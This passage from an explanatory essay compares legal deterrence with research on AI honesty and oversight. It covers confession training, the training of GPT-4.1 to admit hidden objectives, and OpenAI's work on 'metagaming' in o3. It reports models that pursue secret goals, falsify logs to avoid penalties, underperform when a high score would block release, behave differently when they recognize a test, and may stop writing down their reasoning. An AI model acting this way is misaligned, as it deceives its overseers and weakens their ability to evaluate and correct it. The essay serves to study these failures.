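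The separation solves the problem Feng and colleagues found, where an admission received the same low score as the failure it described. It also makes confession training quite different from a self-report discount. Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a company that confesses still pays a fine, so it still has a reason to follow the rule. In confession training, the model is rewarded for confessing and keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving. This can improve reporting, but it gives the model no reason to behave better.

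A legislature would be very unlikely to let companies keep the profit from any violation they admitted. A developer has more reason to accept such a bargain, because a confession can reveal a scoring flaw that it can then fix. But if the developer uses confessions to decide what to penalize in the next round of training, confessing may again lead to penalties for the model. The summary does not indicate whether confessions would stay honest under those conditions.

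In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that training a model to admit trivial mistakes can teach it to admit serious misconduct. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it answered honestly when the user asked whether its previous response was true.

Li and colleagues then gave the model tasks with a second objective and instructed it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to arrange flights for a group of visitors while booking only with one expensive airline. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. Afterward, they questioned the model.

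The original model always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases where it had none. Questioning scored 0.98 for the retrained model and 0 for the original on a standard measure of detection, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms. Further questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model revealed just as much when Li and colleagues gave it an innocent cover story.

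The method had several weaknesses:

- The retrained model completed its secret objectives about as often as before and was equally good at avoiding suspicion while doing so.
- It was less candid when Li and colleagues asked whether its behavior was harmful, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful.
- It denied more when the questioning began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.
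- It admitted what its instructions had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

The third weakness resembles the lesson of *Bronston*, that getting the truth depends partly on the questioner. The last one limits how far the result extends, because Li and colleagues wrote the secret objective into the model's instructions, and the model could report it by describing text it had just read. A model might have much more difficulty describing a goal it picked up during training, even if it were willing to.

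Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary work, since the same internal numbers produce both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that the developer switches off while the model works and on afterward. Developers can then make the add-on as cautious as they like without making the main model worse. The add-on can report the main model's misconduct but doesn't deter it, since it leaves the model's conduct unchanged.

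### Tests that the model recognizes

All these methods depend on tests to show whether they worked. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to *scheme*, which means covertly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. They found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. A lower rate of scheming after training could therefore mean that the model had become more trustworthy or better at recognizing tests.

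In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning, beyond what the task describes, about how someone might score or monitor the model. They traced it to a stage of o3's training that rewarded ability and included no safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

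The model's reasoning also responded to consequences. In one test, the model was told that a high score would prevent its release, which gave it a possible motive to underperform. Reasoning about the test became much more common during training. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent release, they found no such increase. This is closer to legal deterrence than the rest of training is, because the model was taking into account a consequence that had not happened yet. It also has the usual weakness of deterrence, which is that a model that behaves well because it expects a check may behave worse where it expects none, much as Danish taxpayers evaded tax mainly on income that nobody else reported.

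Later training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects on o3. These are the rates before it and in the released model:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming when a high score would block release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

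The drop in metagaming on the log test has two possible explanations, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which is correct. The model may have stopped reasoning about oversight because it now behaved well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down, just as mentions of hacks disappeared in Google's run. A regulator who saw only the last two columns of the log test's row would miss this uncertainty and conclude that o3 had almost stopped falsifying records.

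On the test of underperformance, both rates rose. A third test gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim success. Metagaming fell only slightly on that test, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. Alignment training can therefore leave metagaming in place, perhaps because guessing what will score well is useful in almost any kind of training.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations sampled from internal use of OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down. Because metagaming is so much more common in tests, models could behave differently there than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did.

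Training directly against metagaming could make it harder to detect without removing it, which would repeat the original problem. OpenAI is therefore using the reasoning that current models still write out to check whether new detection methods work. It may not have long to do so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
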